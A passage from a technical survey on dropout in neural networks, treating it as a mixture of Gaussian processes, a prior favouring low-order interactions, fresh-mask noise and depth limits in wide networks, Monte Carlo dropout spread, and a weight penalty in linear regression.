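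One can also simplify the mixture without turning it into a single GP. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) addresses a similar problem, in which the output of a dropout layer with n units is a mixture with 2ⁿ components. It compresses such mixtures into smaller ones and gives an upper bound on the resulting error, which matching the mean and covariance does not provide.

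### Two inputs, of which one matters

With several observations, the mixture can also learn which inputs are on, because Bayes' rule weights each mask by the marginal likelihood of the data under it. If C_r is the matrix of covariances k_r between the N observed points and s² is the noise variance, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

−½ yᵀ(C_r + s²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(C_r + s²I) − (N/2) log 2π.

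The first term measures how well the mask fits the data. The second penalizes flexibility, because a prior that spreads its probability over many possible data sets assigns less to each of them.

Suppose there are two inputs, each either 0 or L, and four observations, one at each corner of the resulting square. L is many length-scales long, so each kernel factor is 1 if the coordinates agree and nearly 0 if they differ. The output depends only on the first input, and is 1 when x₁ = 0 and −1 when x₁ = L. The noise variance is 0.1. Since p = 0.5, each of the four masks has prior probability 1/4.

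| Inputs on | Log marginal likelihood, without the constant | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Both | −2.01 | 0.07 |
| Neither | −17.25 | below 0.0000001 |
| Second only | −18.44 | below 0.0000001 |

If the first input is off, the difference between 1 and −1 has to be noise, which is extremely unlikely. The mask with both inputs on can fit the data, but it makes the four values independent, so the outputs would stay the same as x₂ changes only by coincidence. With only the first input on, outputs at points that differ only in x₂ have to agree apart from noise, which makes the data about 14 times as probable as with both inputs on.

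The probability that the second input is on therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.07. It would fall to 0.23 if the keep probability were 0.8, and to 0.002 if it were the 0.025 used by Savitsky and colleagues.

The prediction at a new point where x₁ = 0 and x₂ is far from both 0 and L depends on which inputs are on. If only the first input is on, the prediction is 0.95 with variance 0.05. If both are on, the new point is unrelated to the data, so the prediction is 0 with variance 1. The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of these predictions, 0.89. Its variance is the average of the components' variances plus the variance of their means, as Dance and Paige set out for mixtures of this type. These are 0.11 and 0.06, for a total of 0.17.

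For comparison, suppose the four observations are at the same points, but the output depends only on the second input. The mixture then learns that the second input matters and that the first probably doesn't. The new point's x₂ value is unlike any in the data, so the prediction there returns to the prior.

| Model | Output depends on x₁: mean | Output depends on x₁: variance | Output depends on x₂: mean | Output depends on x₂: variance |
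|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Additive GP | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Original GP, no dropout | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The additive GP has a variance of 0.69 in both cases, which is too high when only the first input matters and too low when only the second does.

More data would not remove this difference. Suppose we kept observing the function at x₁ = 0, with many widely separated values of x₂, and always found values near 1. The mixture would put almost all its posterior weight on the second input being off, and its variance at the new point would approach zero. In the additive GP, the function is a sum of four parts, and the observations would determine only the constant and the part that depends on x₁. The other two parts depend on x₂, and the data provide no information about their values at the new point. Each has a variance of 1/4, so the total variance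 could never fall below 0.5. With a fixed kernel, the additive GP cannot adjust to the growing evidence that x₂ is irrelevant.

In practice people rarely keep the kernel fixed. If they fit the length-scales by maximising the marginal likelihood, the length-scale of x₂ can grow until that input has almost no effect, as in Cai's example. The outputs then influence the variance through the fitted kernel. This recovers much of what the mixture learns. However, the fit gives each length-scale a single value, so the predictions don't reflect any remaining doubt about which inputs matter. In the four-point example, this doubt is the 7% probability that both inputs are on, and it accounts for most of the mixture's variance of 0.17.

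## Whether input dropout favours simple interactions

Many real functions may be sums of terms that each depend on only a few inputs. The price of a car, for instance, is roughly the sum of prices for its separate features. For such functions, a prior that gives more weight to terms with few inputs should generalize better than one in which all the inputs interact, which could partly explain why dropout works. Whether dropout provides such a prior depends on how it divides the variance between terms of different orders, where a term's order is the number of inputs it depends on.

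### The variance at each order

In the dropout kernel derived above, the variance of each subset of inputs is the probability of the mask that keeps exactly those inputs. The total variance at order m is therefore the probability that exactly m of the D inputs are kept, so the variance is distributed across orders as a binomial centred on pD.

With D = 10 and p = 0.5, order 5 has 25% of the variance and orders 4 to 6 together have 66%. Functions of a single input have 1%. Every subset has the same variance, 1/1024, so the middle orders dominate only because they contain the most subsets. There are 252 subsets of five inputs but only ten single inputs. At p = 0.8, a more typical value for inputs, the average order is 8, and orders 0 to 2 together have less than 0.01% of the variance. The original product kernel is a single term of order 10, so dropout does shift variance towards smaller subsets,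 but most of the variance is still in interactions among several inputs.

### Overlap between orders

This count overstates the prior's complexity because terms of different order overlap. A function drawn from a one-dimensional kernel k₁ has a random average height, so the kernel contains a constant part. The product k₁k₂ then includes functions of x₁ alone and of x₂ alone, as well as true interactions.

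Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022), in *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, show how this affects a fitted model. They generated data from x₁² − 2x₂ + cos(3x₁)sin(5x₂) and fitted an additive GP from nine random starting points, reaching three different solutions. In the solution they plot in detail, the interaction term had absorbed part of the quadratic term in x₁ and part of the linear term in x₂.

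Their remedy is to require each one-dimensional function to average to zero over the distribution of its input. Let S be the average of f over that distribution. Conditioning the GP on S = 0 gives another GP, with kernel

k̃(x, x′) = k(x, x′) − Cov(S, f(x)) × Cov(S, f(x′)) / Var(S).

This is the usual formula for a GP's posterior covariance, with "the average is zero" as the single noise-free observation. Products of these kernels give the interaction terms, and a separate constant term accounts for the function's overall height. Lu and colleagues call the result the orthogonal additive kernel. With it, all nine fits reached the same solution and recovered the right components. The terms are orthogonal only if the inputs are independent, which real inputs often aren't. *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes* (2026) centres the covariance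 matrices to similar effect and similarly assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated.

Removing the overlap assigns much more of the dropout prior's variance to lower orders. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and each kernel factor is squared-exponential with ℓ = 1, the variance of S is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, so only 0.42 of a one-dimensional function's variance comes from changes in its input. For a product of D such factors, the variance across orders again follows a binomial distribution, but with success probability 0.42 instead of 1. Dropout multiplies this probability by p.

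| Order | Counting subsets, p = 0.5 | Overlap removed, no dropout | Overlap removed, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 24.9% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 9.9% | 30.1% |
| 3 | 11.7% | 19.4% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 20.5% | 24.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 24.6% | 21.8% | 3.2% |
| 6 or more | 37.7% | 20.7% | 0.8% |

With ten inputs, dropout raises the share of interaction orders 0 to 2 from 13% to 64%. The shares depend only on the covariance, so they are the same for the mixture and the additive GP.

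Dropout can give a prior that favours simple functions, but this depends on the length-scales and the number of inputs. The average order in the last column is 2.1. It would be 4.6 with ℓ = 0.1, because short length-scales leave little constant part to remove, and 21 with ℓ = 1 and 100 inputs.

### Learning the weights from data

A GP can weight the orders of interaction differently from dropout. In *Additive Gaussian Processes*, Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen chose the variance of each order, together with the length-scales, by maximising the marginal likelihood.

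They computed the kernel with the Newton–Girard formulas, which use sums of powers to find the sum of the products of the factors k_d over all subsets of a given size. If s₁ is the sum of the factors and s₂ is the sum of their squares, the sum over all pairs is (s₁² − s₂)/2. For factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, this gives (2.89 − 1.29)/2 = 0.8, the same as adding the three products directly. Each higher order follows from the lower ones in the same way.

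They compared this model with a standard squared-exponential GP, a GP restricted to functions of single inputs, and Bach's hierarchical kernel learning. Bach's method selects which subsets to include but, like dropout, fixes their relative weights in advance. The table gives the mean squared error over ten train-test splits and the orders to which the additive GP assigned most variance.

| Data set | Standard GP | Single inputs only | Fixed weights (Bach) | Learned weights | Main orders learned |
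|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.157 | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.089 | 1st (71%) |
| Pumadyn | 0.317 | 0.598 | 0.346 | 0.316 | 8th (99.5%) |
| Servo | 0.126 | 0.281 | 0.199 | 0.110 | 1st (59%), 2nd (27%) |
| Housing | 0.092 | 0.161 | 0.151 | 0.102 | 3rd (81%), 10th (13%) |

The additive GP's one large gain over the standard GP was on concrete, where its error was 43% lower. The two models tied on a synthetic data set. The additive GP made fewer errors on four of six classification tasks and more on the other two. It also beat Bach's method on every regression data set, but this is weak evidence about the effect of fixed weights, because Bach's method also sets its other parameters differently, by cross-validation.

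Taken at face value, the learned weights look very different from a binomial distribution. On the liver data, which have six inputs, the model put 99.7% of the variance on order 3, while dropout can put at most about a third there. On the heart data, the model put 78% on order 1 and 22% on order 10, with almost nothing in between. The weights on the concrete data come closer, but matching their 71% share for single inputs would require a keep probability of about 0.09.

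However, overlap makes these weights unreliable. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiments with the orthogonal kernel and measured how much of the fitted function's variance each term explained. For Pumadyn, which had seemed to need an eight-way interaction, just two functions of single inputs and one of a pair explained over 99% of the variance, with no loss of accuracy. None of the regression data sets needed terms above order 3. Later work assumes this pattern. *Optimal Kernel Learning for Gaussian Process Models with High-Dimensional Input* (2025) treats terms in one or two inputs as sufficient in most circumstances, and *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist* (2026) describes high-order terms as usually unnecessary.

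In an appendix, Lu and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to using dropout's own weights. They replaced the learned order weights with the product of (1 + k̃_d) over all inputs. Apart from the zero-mean constraint and an overall scale, this is the dropout kernel with p = 0.5, or with a separate keep probability for each input if each k̃_d has its own variance. On the concrete dataset, the shares of orders 1, 2 and 3 were 71%, 16% and 13%, compared with 97%, 2.6% and 0.3% for learned weights. The fixed-weight kernel thus gave a more complicated account of the data, and it was harder to fit, but it predicted about equally well.

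### Interactions in trained networks

These results concern priors, but *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020) makes a similar argument about neural networks trained with dropout. It defines a k-way interaction as variation that k inputs explain together and no smaller group of them can explain. This definition gives the same decomposition as the orthogonal kernel.

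The argument starts from a product of k functions, each of one input and each zero when that input is zero. If dropout switches off any of the k inputs, the product becomes zero. If each input is kept independently with probability p, the product survives with probability pᵏ, so its average over masks is pᵏ times its original value. At p = 0.5, a single-input effect keeps 50% of its size and a four-way interaction keeps 6.25%. (The paper's text gives 12.5% for the four-way case, which contradicts its theorem.) For interactions of other forms, the average has an additional term, because switching off some of the inputs can leave a function of the rest.

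The theorem leaves out the usual division of each surviving input by p, but dropout can still shrink interactions when the division is included. The average of x₁x₂…x_k over masks is then exactly x₁x₂…x_k, but its mean square grows by a factor of 1/pᵏ. When the inputs are independent with mean zero and training minimises squared error, the best coefficient for this noisier term is pᵏ instead of 1, so the interaction shrinks by the same factor.

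Lengerich and colleagues also apply the factor pᵏ to the gradients, so that a network learns high-order interactions more slowly. They argue that this roughly cancels the growth in the number of possible interactions, but the cancellation is far from complete. With 25 inputs and p = 0.5, the number of k-way interactions times pᵏ is 12.5 for k = 1 and 75 for k = 2, and it rises until k = 8. Without dropout it would rise until k = 12. The product would be larger for single inputs than for pairs only if p were below 1/12. As with the prior, dropout shifts weight towards simpler functions without making the simplest ones dominant.

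The same factor appears in the theory of Boolean functions, whose inputs are bits. If each bit flips with probability η, a k-way component is multiplied by (1 − 2η)ᵏ (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), which equals pᵏ when η = (1 − p)/2. But noise does not always make the best predictor simpler. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) compares Boolean functions with the best predictors of their values from noisy bits. With up to four bits, the predictor was never more sensitive to its inputs than the true function. With more bits, this held in nearly all random cases, but there are exceptions.

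### Experiments on inputs and hidden units

Lengerich and colleagues trained networks on 1,500 examples with 25 random inputs and an unrelated random output, so any interactions the networks learned were spurious. They measured these interactions by fitting decision trees of increasing depth to each trained network, where trees of depth k can capture interactions of up to k inputs. In networks with three hidden layers of 32 units, dropout on the inputs and dropout on the hidden units both reduced the spurious effects, especially the high-order ones.

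With the layers widened to 128 units, input dropout worked as well as before, but hidden dropout had only a small effect. The argument explains this difference, because with hidden dropout k counts the hidden units that have to act together, and a single hidden unit can already combine many inputs. The result also fits the earlier finding that dropout on an infinitely wide layer only rescales the prior, although that proof does not cover trained networks.

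If dropout mainly suppresses interactions, it should help less when the true function contains them. The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. Lengerich and colleagues added k random features to a set of newsgroup texts, and a new class that was correct whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. They report that the best keep probability rose from 0.625 for k = 1 to 0.75 for k = 2 and 0.875 for k = 3. But for k = 3, accuracy stayed between 0.39 and 0.41 for every keep probability from 0.5 to 1, with standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02, so it is hard to tell which value is best. On New York bicycle hire data, where demand depends on real interactions, networks did best with no dropout. The size of the data set could also explain this, since dropout has less overfitting to prevent when data are plentiful.

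Plentiful data can make dropout unhelpful even when the true function is simple. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to five million simulated particle collisions with eight inputs, and ten terms of order 1 or 2 captured 96% of the fitted function's variance. The model's area under the curve, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, was 0.865. They quote earlier results for neural networks on the same task, which scored 0.867 without dropout and 0.856 with it.

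Other ways of limiting a network don't seem to have the same effect. In the pure-noise experiment, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced high-order interactions only modestly, and the networks learned constant functions when its strength exceeded 0.2. In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) directly penalised interactions between inputs and report that this improved performance, which supports the idea that suppressing interactions is useful in itself.

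Two studies examine how dropout changes what hidden units represent, rather than how a network combines its inputs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained small networks to compute the parity of four bits (whether the number of ones is odd), which is a pure four-way interaction. Dropout reduced the effective number of features in the hidden layer by up to 50%, with smaller reductions in wider networks. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) found that in networks trained on handwritten digits, dropout concentrated the relevant information in smaller groups of hidden units.

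A network can compute a function without interactions even when its weights depend on one another. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, found that training with dropout produces negative weights on some simple data sets where the output is the sum of the inputs. They present this as a counterpoint to Hinton and colleagues' original explanation that dropout discourages units from relying on one another.

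## Fresh masks in wide networks

The GP priors described so far use one mask for a whole function, but dropout training uses a fresh mask at every evaluation. In a wide network, fresh masks also lead to a GP, but part of its variance is noise that changes between evaluations, even at the same input. Across several layers of dropout, this noise accumulates and inputs gradually become indistinguishable under the prior.

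### The original Gaussian process plus noise

Consider again the wide network with one hidden layer and kernel k(x, x′) = σ²E[h(x)h(x′)]. Dropout multiplies the output of unit i by rᵢ/p in one evaluation and by rᵢ′/p in another. In the wide limit, the covariance between the two evaluations is

σ²E[h(x)h(x′)] × E[rᵢrᵢ′]/p².

The two masks are independent, so E[rᵢrᵢ′] = p² and the last factor is 1. The covariance is therefore k(x, x′), the same as without dropout. The variance of a single evaluation involves only one mask, so the factor is μ₂ = 1/p and the variance is k(x, x)/p.

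The limit is again Gaussian, so we get the same distribution if we draw a function from the original GP and add independent Gaussian noise to each evaluation, with variance

((1 − p)/p) × k(x, x).

Two evaluations at the same input therefore have correlation p, as in the earlier example with a single hidden unit. At p = 0.5, half of the variance is noise. An output bias raises the correlation because dropout leaves the bias unchanged across evaluations. If the bias has variance k(x, x), the correlation at p = 0.5 is 2/3.

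The noise variance depends on the input whenever k(x, x) does. For rectified linear units without biases, k(x, x) is proportional to the squared length of the input vector, so doubling the input quadruples the noise variance. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the result to deep networks with dropout on the last hidden layer only. There too, dropout changes only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, and the same holds for the neural tangent kernel.

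Predictions use the usual GP formulas, with ((1 − p)/p) × k(xᵢ, xᵢ) added to the noise variance s² at each training input xᵢ. In the earlier example with f(0) = 1 and f(2) = 2, a keep probability of 0.5 adds noise of variance 1 to each observation. The prediction at the midpoint falls from 1.60 to 0.85, and the variance of the underlying function there rises from 0.35 to 0.66. A new evaluation at the midpoint has its own mask, which adds a further 1 to the variance, for a total of 1.66. At x = 0 the prediction is 0.57 instead of the observed 1 because, under the model, the mask accounts for part of each observation.

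Fresh masks can therefore regularize an infinitely wide layer, while a shared mask only rescales the prior. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) classified images with neural tangent kernels, adding ε times the average diagonal entry to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix. Increasing ε had much the same effect as stopping gradient descent earlier, and in most cases a non-zero ε gave the best validation results. If all inputs have the same variance, dropout on one hidden layer adds the same kind of term to the GP kernel, with ε = (1 − p)/p. But Lee and colleagues tuned ε for each experiment, and their results do not show that the values implied by common choices of p, such as ε = 1 for p = 0.5, work well.

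### Several layers of dropout

If the lower layers also use dropout, the covariance between different inputs changes too. Pretorius, Kamper and Kroon (2019), in *On the expected behaviour of noise regularised deep neural networks*, derived the kernel for deep rectified networks. Suppose that there are no biases and that each weight has variance σ_w² divided by the number of incoming units. Let v be the variance of a unit's input in one layer, and let c be the correlation between its values in two evaluations with equal variance. In the next layer these become

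v_next = (σ_w²/2p) × v,

c_next = p × F(c), with F(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)]/π.

The factor of 1/2 appears because a rectified unit halves the mean square of a zero-mean Gaussian input. F describes how a layer without dropout changes the correlation. Since F(1) = 1, two identical inputs stay identical if p = 1. *Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) gives the correlation formula in this form.

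With dropout at p = 0.5, the correlation between two evaluations of the same input falls from 1 to 0.50 after one layer, then to 0.30, 0.24 and 0.22 after the next three. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0, it rises to 0.16, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22 over the same four layers. By then, two evaluations of the same input have almost the same correlation under the prior as evaluations of two unrelated inputs. If every pair of evaluations has a correlation of 0.22, the function is a random constant, which accounts for 22% of the variance, plus independent noise, which accounts for the other 78%, and neither depends on the input.

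The limiting correlation c* solves c* = pF(c*). Near this limit, each layer multiplies the remaining difference from c* by p(1 − arccos(c*)/π). This multiplier determines the depth scale ξ, the number of layers over which the difference shrinks by a factor of e.

| Keep probability p | Limiting correlation | Depth scale ξ, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 14.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 6.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 2.3 |
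| 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.8 |

Without dropout, a very deep rectified network also loses the differences between inputs, since every correlation c drifts towards 1. But this drift is slow and has no fixed depth scale, because 1 − c shrinks as the inverse square of the depth.

As p approaches zero, the limiting correlation also approaches zero and the covariance matrix becomes diagonal. An observation then gives no information about any other evaluation. Pretorius and colleagues describe this as a stronger prior towards simple functions away from the training points. That description fits the average prediction, which returns to a constant between observations, but not draws from the prior. In their one-dimensional example with 20 layers, draws became more erratic as μ₂ rose from 1 to 2, as expected when most of the variance is independent noise.

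### The critical weight variance

In the formula for v, each layer multiplies the variance by σ_w²/(2p), so the variance stays constant only if σ_w² = 2p, or equivalently 2/μ₂. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (Pretorius, 2018) identified this critical value for random networks, and the 2019 paper carried it over to GPs. The standard choice for rectified networks, σ_w² = 2, ignores dropout and so multiplies the variance by 1/p in each layer. After 20 layers, the variance has grown 87-fold at p = 0.8 and about a million-fold at p = 0.5.

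Away from the critical value, the variance in a very deep network goes to an extreme or forgets the input:

| Weight variance σ_w² | Without biases | With biases |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2p | Goes to zero | Approaches the same constant for every input |
| Exactly 2p | Keeps its initial value | Grows in proportion to depth |
| Above 2p | Goes to infinity | Goes to infinity |

At the critical value, biases increase the variance slowly. A bias variance of 0.05 adds only about 1 over 20 layers. With additive instead of multiplicative noise, no choice of weight and bias variance avoids these extremes.

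Pretorius and colleagues tested the critical value with 20-layer GPs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 1,000 training images from each. They varied σ_w² and μ₂ from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.01, without biases. The accurate models lay in a band around σ_w² = 2/μ₂. The band was wide with 10 layers, but with 50 layers only models very close to the critical value did well.

These tests support the critical value less strongly than they appear to. In a rectified network without biases, changing σ_w² multiplies the whole kernel by a constant and leaves every correlation unchanged. At p = 0.5 with 50 layers, raising σ_w² from 1 to 1.1 multiplies the kernel by about 117, and lowering it to 0.9 divides the kernel by about 194. Rescaling a kernel affects the mean prediction only by changing the kernel's size relative to the observation noise s². Apart from this effect and rounding errors, the tested models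 with the same μ₂ should have made the same predictions. The results therefore show that a deep kernel needs a sensible overall scale, which could also be set by fitting the output variance to the data. The critical value matters more for a network trained by gradient descent, because exploding or vanishing signals make training unstable.

Pretorius and colleagues also suggest that GPs near the critical value may give more reliable uncertainty estimates. Among those models, accuracy and average predictive variance had a correlation of −0.68, compared with −0.059 among models far from the critical value. But these correlations are across models with different amounts of noise. More noise lowers accuracy and raises the variance, which is enough to produce a negative correlation even if no individual model is more uncertain about the images it gets wrong.

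### How dropout limits trainable depth

If a deep network maps all inputs to equally similar representations, gradient descent has little information for telling the inputs apart. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) tested whether this limits how deep a trainable network can be. Their theory covers bounded units such as the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function with values between −1 and 1. Without dropout, such networks have two phases. When the weights are small, all inputs converge to the same representation as they pass through the layers, while large weights make even similar inputs dissimilar. At the boundary between the phases, the depth scale ξ goes to infinity, so differences between inputs can survive through any number of layers.

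Fresh masks remove this boundary. At the boundary, and whenever the weights are small, the theory without dropout relies on identical inputs staying identical, but two different masks make them differ at the very next layer. The depth scale is therefore finite for every weight variance, however weak the dropout. (With one mask for both inputs, identical representations would stay identical, and the boundary would survive.)

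Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers. Without dropout, the networks could fit their training data if they had no more than about 6ξ layers. With dropout, training on MNIST failed beyond about 100 layers, even at p = 0.99. (They call this number the "dropout rate", although in their formulas it is the probability of keeping a unit.)

The dropout experiment also helped identify what limits trainable depth. Near the old boundary, dropout leaves the size of the gradients stable but makes the gradients from different examples less correlated. The trainable depth followed the depth scale for correlations. If only gradient size mattered, networks with dropout should have trained at much greater depths. *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) studies the gradients in more detail and reports a more precise estimate of the maximum depth than the original rule.

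The theory of Schoenholz and colleagues does not cover rectified units, which are unbounded. Pretorius found that stronger noise reduces the depth to which differences between inputs survive in rectified networks too, even at the critical weight variance. This depth limit may matter more in practice than the exact weight variance. According to *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019), the depth limits for weight variances close to the critical value exceed the depth of most networks used in practice.

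Fernandez Sarmiento calculated that, as dropout weakens, the depth scale grows in proportion to (1 − p)^(−1/2) for smooth units at the old boundary and (1 − p)^(−1/3) for rectified units. Cutting the dropout rate tenfold therefore multiplies the depth scale by about 3.2 for smooth units but only 2.2 for rectified ones. The difference comes from the kink in the rectified function at zero. When two nearly equal signals fall on opposite sides of zero, the unit passes one and blocks the other. The table above shows a ratio of 2.3 between p = 0.999 and p = 0.99, close to the theoretical 2.2 for weak dropout.

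A longer depth scale does not necessarily mean better predictions. Fernandez Sarmiento trained six-layer rectified networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with an average dropout rate of 0.1. The theoretical depth scale is the same whether all the dropout is in the first three layers or the last three, but the best test accuracy was 43.1% with dropout in the first three and 40.6% with dropout in the last three. Networks without dropout, whose theoretical depth scale is infinite, reached only 38.8%.

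Training also changes the correlations. In a twelve-layer network with a dropout rate of 0.001, the average correlation between different images at the last hidden layer was 0.90 before training, as the recursion predicts, and 0.76 after 35 epochs. The recursion applies only to plain fully connected networks before training. Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so preserve differences over many more layers. Fernandez Sarmiento notes that the effect of dropout in such networks has not yet been derived.

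### Random masks over fixed weights

In the results above, both the weights and the masks are random. Monte Carlo dropout uses one trained network, so only the masks vary. For one hidden layer, let aᵢ be the contribution of unit i to the output at some input, including its output weight and any scaling. Over random masks, the output has

mean = a₁ + … + a_K,

variance = ((1 − p)/p) × (a₁² + … + a_K²).

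In an untrained network with the usual factor of 1/√K, aᵢ = wᵢhᵢ(x)/√K. As K grows, the sum of the aᵢ² approaches k(x, x), so the variance over masks approaches ((1 − p)/p) × k(x, x), which is the noise term from the fresh-mask kernel. The total prior variance is k(x, x)/p, of which k(x, x) comes from the weights and the rest from the masks. The share from the masks does not shrink as the network becomes wider.

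*Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks* proves that if a deep network's weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian and then fixed, the distribution of its output over random masks approaches a Gaussian as the width grows. This is harder to prove than the case where the weights stay random because, from the second dropout layer on, units depend on the same masks in earlier layers and so are not independent. When the weights are drawn independently, the resulting correlations vanish in the limit of infinite width.

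Trained networks can behave differently. The same paper reports an experiment with seven hidden layers of 1,000 hyperbolic-tangent units, trained at p = 0.8 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The experimenters ran each test image through the trained network 30,000 times with different masks and recorded the inputs to units in the last hidden layer. The inputs had a Gaussian distribution for about 40% of the units, a skewed Gaussian for 40%, and exponential tails for 20%, which make extreme values much more common than under a Gaussian. Before training, the distributions were clearly Gaussian.

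The cause appears to be dependence between the weights. When the experimenters shuffled the entries of the trained weight matrices, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, the distributions again looked like those of an untrained network. They also built untrained 50-layer networks with slightly correlated weights. The distributions had exponential tails in every layer after the first, and at the 13th layer the tails were about as strong with 2,000 units per layer as with 100. Widening the network therefore does not make the distribution Gaussian if the correlations persist.

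The shape of the distribution also depended on the input. Its tails were lightest for training images, heavier for test images, and heaviest for images made by superimposing two training images, although individual images varied a lot. A Gaussian approximation to the spread may therefore be least accurate on unfamiliar inputs, where people most want to know the uncertainty.

### Why the spread can vanish

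Ziyin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* that if a network minimises the expected squared error under dropout, its prediction variance on the training set goes to zero as the dropout layer becomes wider. This seems to conflict with the Gaussian limit.

The expected squared error at a training point is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance over masks. Suppose some network of moderate size fits the training data exactly without dropout. A wider network can copy each of that network's hidden units many times and divide the output weights by the number of copies. The average input to the next layer stays the same, and the noise averages out because it is independent across copies. Adding enough copies therefore makes the expected error arbitrarily small. The best wide network must do at least as well,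 so its variance must also go to zero.

The simplest case has K identical units that together produce an output of y, so that each contributes y/K. The formulas above give a mean of y and a variance of y²(1 − p)/(pK). The standard deviation relative to the mean is

√((1 − p)/(pK)).

At p = 0.5 this is 32% for 10 units, 10% for 100 and 3% for 1,000. Dividing y equally between K units gives the smallest possible sum of squares, and hence the smallest variance.

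The two results differ because they concern different weights. In the untrained network, the contributions have size 1/√K and random signs, so they largely cancel in the mean while their squares add up to a constant. In the network with identical units, the contributions have size 1/K and the same sign. One can express both cases with an effective number of units,

K_eff = (a₁ + … + a_K)²/(a₁² + … + a_K²),

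which replaces K in the formula for the relative spread. With identical units K_eff equals K, while with random signs it is typically around 1, however wide the layer is.

A trained network can lie anywhere between these cases. Suppose that 10,000 units start with contributions of +0.01 or −0.01 that sum to zero, and that training adds 0.0001 to each. The average prediction is now 1, which is perfect if the target is 1. But the squares of the contributions still sum to about 1, so at p = 0.5 the standard deviation over masks is also about 1. With equal contributions of 0.0001, it would be 0.01. Training with dropout favours equal contributions because they reduce the expected squared error from about 1 to 0.0001, but it may take a long time to reach them. If only the output weights are trained, with the factor of 1/√K in front, a learning rate that fits the average prediction in a few steps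 takes a number of steps proportional to K to remove the random part of the contributions.

The theorem of Ziyin and colleagues does not establish whether training reaches the minimum. It requires squared error and a network large enough to fit the training data, and its result for dropout covers only a single dropout layer. They illustrate it with trained networks of 10, 50 and 500 hidden units, whose predictions visibly spread less as width increases.

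Chizat and colleagues proved that in the wide limit the network's predictions follow a deterministic path during training, even though the masks are random. They scale the output by 1/K, so each unit's contribution has size 1/K from the start. The noise that masks add to the output affects the path only if p and the learning rate both shrink in proportion to 1/K. With p that small, only a few units are on at each step.

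They also tested the mask's effects on gradient updates and on outputs separately, using a network with 4,000 rectified units and two classes of MNIST digits. When they masked only the gradient updates and computed the output with all units on, performance was almost the same as with ordinary dropout. Also masking the outputs, with an independent mask, did not improve performance and sometimes made it worse. Most of the benefit of dropout in this wide network therefore came from updating random subsets of units, and little from noise in the predictions.

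The skewed and exponential distributions in the Fashion-MNIST network are compatible with vanishing variance. The experimenters rescaled each distribution before comparing its shape with a Gaussian's, so a unit could have exponential tails and still have a tiny variance. They also trained with a different loss, cross-entropy, and measured hidden units instead of the final prediction.

Correlated noise can, however, slow the averaging. The average of K noise terms, each with variance v and correlation ρ between every pair, has variance v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). For 1,000 independent terms this is 0.001v, but a correlation of only 0.05 raises it to 0.051v. In a network with several dropout layers, units in the upper layers share the masks below them, so their noise can be correlated.

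The spread of Monte Carlo dropout predictions therefore depends on the network's width and on how training distributes the output among its units, as well as on the data and p. A small spread at the training inputs is acceptable in itself. A GP with noise-free observations has zero variance there too, but its variance rises away from the data. In the example with identical units, the relative spread is √((1 − p)/(pK)) at every input, so the predictions of a wide network of this kind would have little uncertainty relative to their size, even far from the training data.

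## Dropout as a penalty or prior on weights

As the previous section showed, dropout adds the variance of the predictions over masks to the squared error that training minimises. In a linear model this variance is a simple function of the weights, so dropout amounts to a penalty on them. Many penalties correspond to priors, because maximising a posterior means minimising the training error plus the negative logarithm of the prior.

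### Linear regression

Suppose that the model predicts yₙ by the sum Σᵢ βᵢxₙᵢ, and that dropout multiplies each input xₙᵢ by rₙᵢ/p. The average prediction stays the same, and the variance of the prediction is ((1 − p)/p) × Σᵢ βᵢ²xₙᵢ². The total squared error, averaged over masks, is therefore

Σₙ (yₙ − Σᵢ βᵢxₙᵢ)² + ((1 − p)/p) × Σᵢ βᵢ²Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = Σₙ xₙᵢ².

The first term is ordinary least squares. The second resembles the ridge regression penalty, λ Σᵢ βᵢ², but its strength differs from input to input. The result is exact, and *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) traces it back to Srivastava and colleagues. The penalty depends only on the mean and variance of the multipliers, so Gaussian noise that matches both gives the same penalty. Sharing a mask across observations doesn't change the result, because each observation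 contributes its own squared error to the total.

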